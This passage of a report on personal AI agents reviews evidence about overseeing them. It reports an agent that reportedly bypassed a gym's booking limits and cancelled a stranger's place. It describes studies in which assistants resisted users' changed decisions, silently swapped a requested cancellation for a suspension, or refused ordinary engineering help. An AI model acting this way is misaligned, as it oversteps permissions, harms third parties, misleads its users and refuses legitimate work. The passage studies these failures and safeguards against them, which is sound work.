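The evidence for the second incident is weaker. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. The agent bypassed the gym's limits and reserved classes months ahead. When he asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list, it cancelled another customer's place. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent's message that he had moved from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, and it replied that it couldn't.

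Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the public evidence comes from Andrew and his agent's messages, as reported by ABC. Bonk's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) relied on the same report. So did the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, in a notice that described the case without confirming it. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says that nobody has identified the other customer, and that no regulator or police force has publicly called the incident an attack.

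The agent reportedly ran on a Claude model, though nobody has said which. Steinberger told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any harness, and that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse.

If the account is accurate, Andrew knew that the agent had gone beyond the gym's booking limits before he asked it about the waiting list. An owner has much less reason to correct an error that benefits her than one that harms her. Andrew did try to put the other customer back, but it was too late. That customer was the person most likely to object, but could not see what the agent was doing.

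The directorate's notice, ASD (2026), advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly those that could affect other people. The advice is sensible, but evidence on approval fatigue suggests many people won't follow it for long.

### A second agent that checks the first

Software could do some of this checking for the owner. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, describe a second agent that examines the first one's plans. They named it after Freud's term for the conscience, and it works like this:

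1. The owner chooses one or more sets of rules, such as a vegan diet or suitability for schoolchildren, and sets how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The main agent makes a plan.
3. Before the main agent can act, the superego compares the plan with the owner's rules and with basic ethical rules that apply to everyone.
4. If there is a conflict, the superego can block the plan, revise it or ask the owner.

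On HarmBench and AgentHarm, two sets of tests built around harmful requests, the superego reduced harm scores by up to 98.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused everything in AgentHarm's harmful set. These are its designers' own best results, on requests that almost anyone would call harmful. They don't show how reliably it would apply an owner's personal rule about deleting mail. A checker that blocked every plan would also score 100% on harmful requests, so an owner would need to know how often the superego blocks ordinary ones.

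A superego might have helped Yue if it had stored her rule outside the conversation that the harness compressed. It would have been less certain to help in the gym case, because hardly anyone would think to write a rule about other people's places on a waiting list, so the basic ethical rules would have had to cover it. The superego is also a model, so it may share the main agent's blind spots. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that running it takes extra work, and that it must be capable enough to recognise a plan whose purpose is disguised.

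### Testing instructions before relying on them

An owner can also check beforehand whether a model follows her instructions. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) built software that does this with an auditing model, GPT-5 Mini. The auditor questions a model that has been given the owner's custom instructions, adapts its messages to the replies, and flags any conversation in which the tested model seems to have broken an instruction.

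The three University of Washington researchers tested GPT-5 Chat with 65 custom instructions that people had shared on Reddit. Offscript flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. Two human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Both found a real violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. An owner would therefore have to read about nine flagged conversations to find two clear violations.

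Models often failed to follow complicated instructions. One user wanted short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to all others, but the model sometimes gave full answers to both. In other cases, the auditor flagged a violation by mistake. For example, it asked a model to copy American spellings exactly, even though the model had been instructed to use Australian spelling, then counted the result as a violation.

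Offscript could help owners simplify instructions that don't work, but at present they would need to be comfortable running scripts. The pilot covered only how models find and present information, so it can't show whether an assistant that can send mail would follow the instruction "ask me before you send anything".

### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which an agent can run, doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on a model's judgement. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions inside one, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. These findings measure people's trust in sandboxes, not how often sandboxes keep an agent's mistake from affecting anything outside them.

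Owners can reasonably watch an agent less closely if it can damage only files that they can restore. This is much less reasonable if the agent can also reach the internet, as MJ Rathbun could from its virtual machine. Andrew's agent did the damage in the gym's booking system, so a sandbox on his computer would have helped only if it had blocked access to that system.

### When earlier conversations outweigh a new request

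An owner may find it harder to control her assistant as it learns more about her. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when users change their minds. In each test, a model and a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the executive's past decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation. For example, after defending the removal, the executive asked for a letter offering Alex the job back.

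Yang ran 270 of these tests on six models, which produced a usable message in 197, or 73%. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only four. Claude rarely refused outright and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. With no earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 messages requested, so the history clearly made models less likely to comply.

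An owner would notice that kind of resistance, but she might miss a change in the message itself. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking the company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses stated that decision. Another 36 announced a pause or a delay instead, and the other 45 withheld the email.

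Yang then tested whether people notice. In an online experiment, 360 American adults worked with an AI assistant on an imaginary $10,000 investment, decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Each participant received one of six scripted versions of the assistant's replies. The table shows four of them.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
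|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

Three-quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it. Some had probably changed their minds, because 43.3% of participants came to prefer a suspension even when the assistant did as they asked. But 11 of the 45 who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People who received the wrong letter were no more likely than those who received the right one to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their minds.

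This is the strongest evidence here against relying on owners to notice errors, since the letter was short and on the screen, and participants had just said what they wanted. But the experiment used imaginary money and only one scenario, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves. Yang also tested long conversations, not memories that carry over between sessions, so the results may not apply to OpenClaw's memory files.

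An assistant's resistance to its user isn't always a fault. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

Clark and colleagues describe a user who had set GPT-5 Chat to give concise answers. When the auditor asked for three paragraphs, it wrote three. They counted this as a possible violation but did not decide which instruction should take priority. An owner probably wants her assistant to keep following "ask before you send" even if she carelessly contradicts it later, but to set aside "I like short letters" when she asks for a long one. She could tell the assistant which of her rules are firm and use permissions to enforce those.

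Yang recommends that assistants separately point out any important departure from a request and get explicit approval for it. Until assistants do this, an owner who changes her mind could start a new session, since models without the earlier conversation wrote what Yang asked for. If her assistant runs on OpenClaw, she can also open its memory files and delete anything out of date.

### Faults that users find first

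Many users still notice problems that developers' tests miss, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Before running any experiments, Yang searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese site Xiaohongshu, and collected 118 relevant reports, including complaints of assistants using old conversations against their users. Yang points out that single-question tests can't easily reveal this problem.

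One engineering student reported that an assistant refused, on safety grounds, to help choose electrical parts for an aerospace project, but gave detailed help when the student signed out and asked again. This was a simple version of the comparison Yang later made, though one attempt isn't enough to establish that the student's history caused the refusal. Users of role-playing systems had already written guides to working around similar behaviour.

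These discoveries help other people only if they reach someone who can fix the fault. Andrew had his agent write to the booking software's supplier, and IBTimes UK implies that the supplier has since fixed the fault. ClawHub has a feature for reporting skills, but developers don't have to respond to reports in the AI Incident Database.

A missing check in a booking system is fairly easy to report because anyone can reproduce it. A letter that an assistant has quietly reworded is much harder to report, because the model may not repeat the change and the cause could be the model, the harness, the owner's instructions or something she said weeks ago. A useful report would include the model and harness versions, the instruction files, the relevant memories and the session record.

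The owner of a self-run assistant can provide all of this if her harness keeps good logs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting logs of what their agents had done. The owner of a hosted assistant may have less to send, but her provider's staff can look for the same fault in other customers' conversations if the provider has kept the session.
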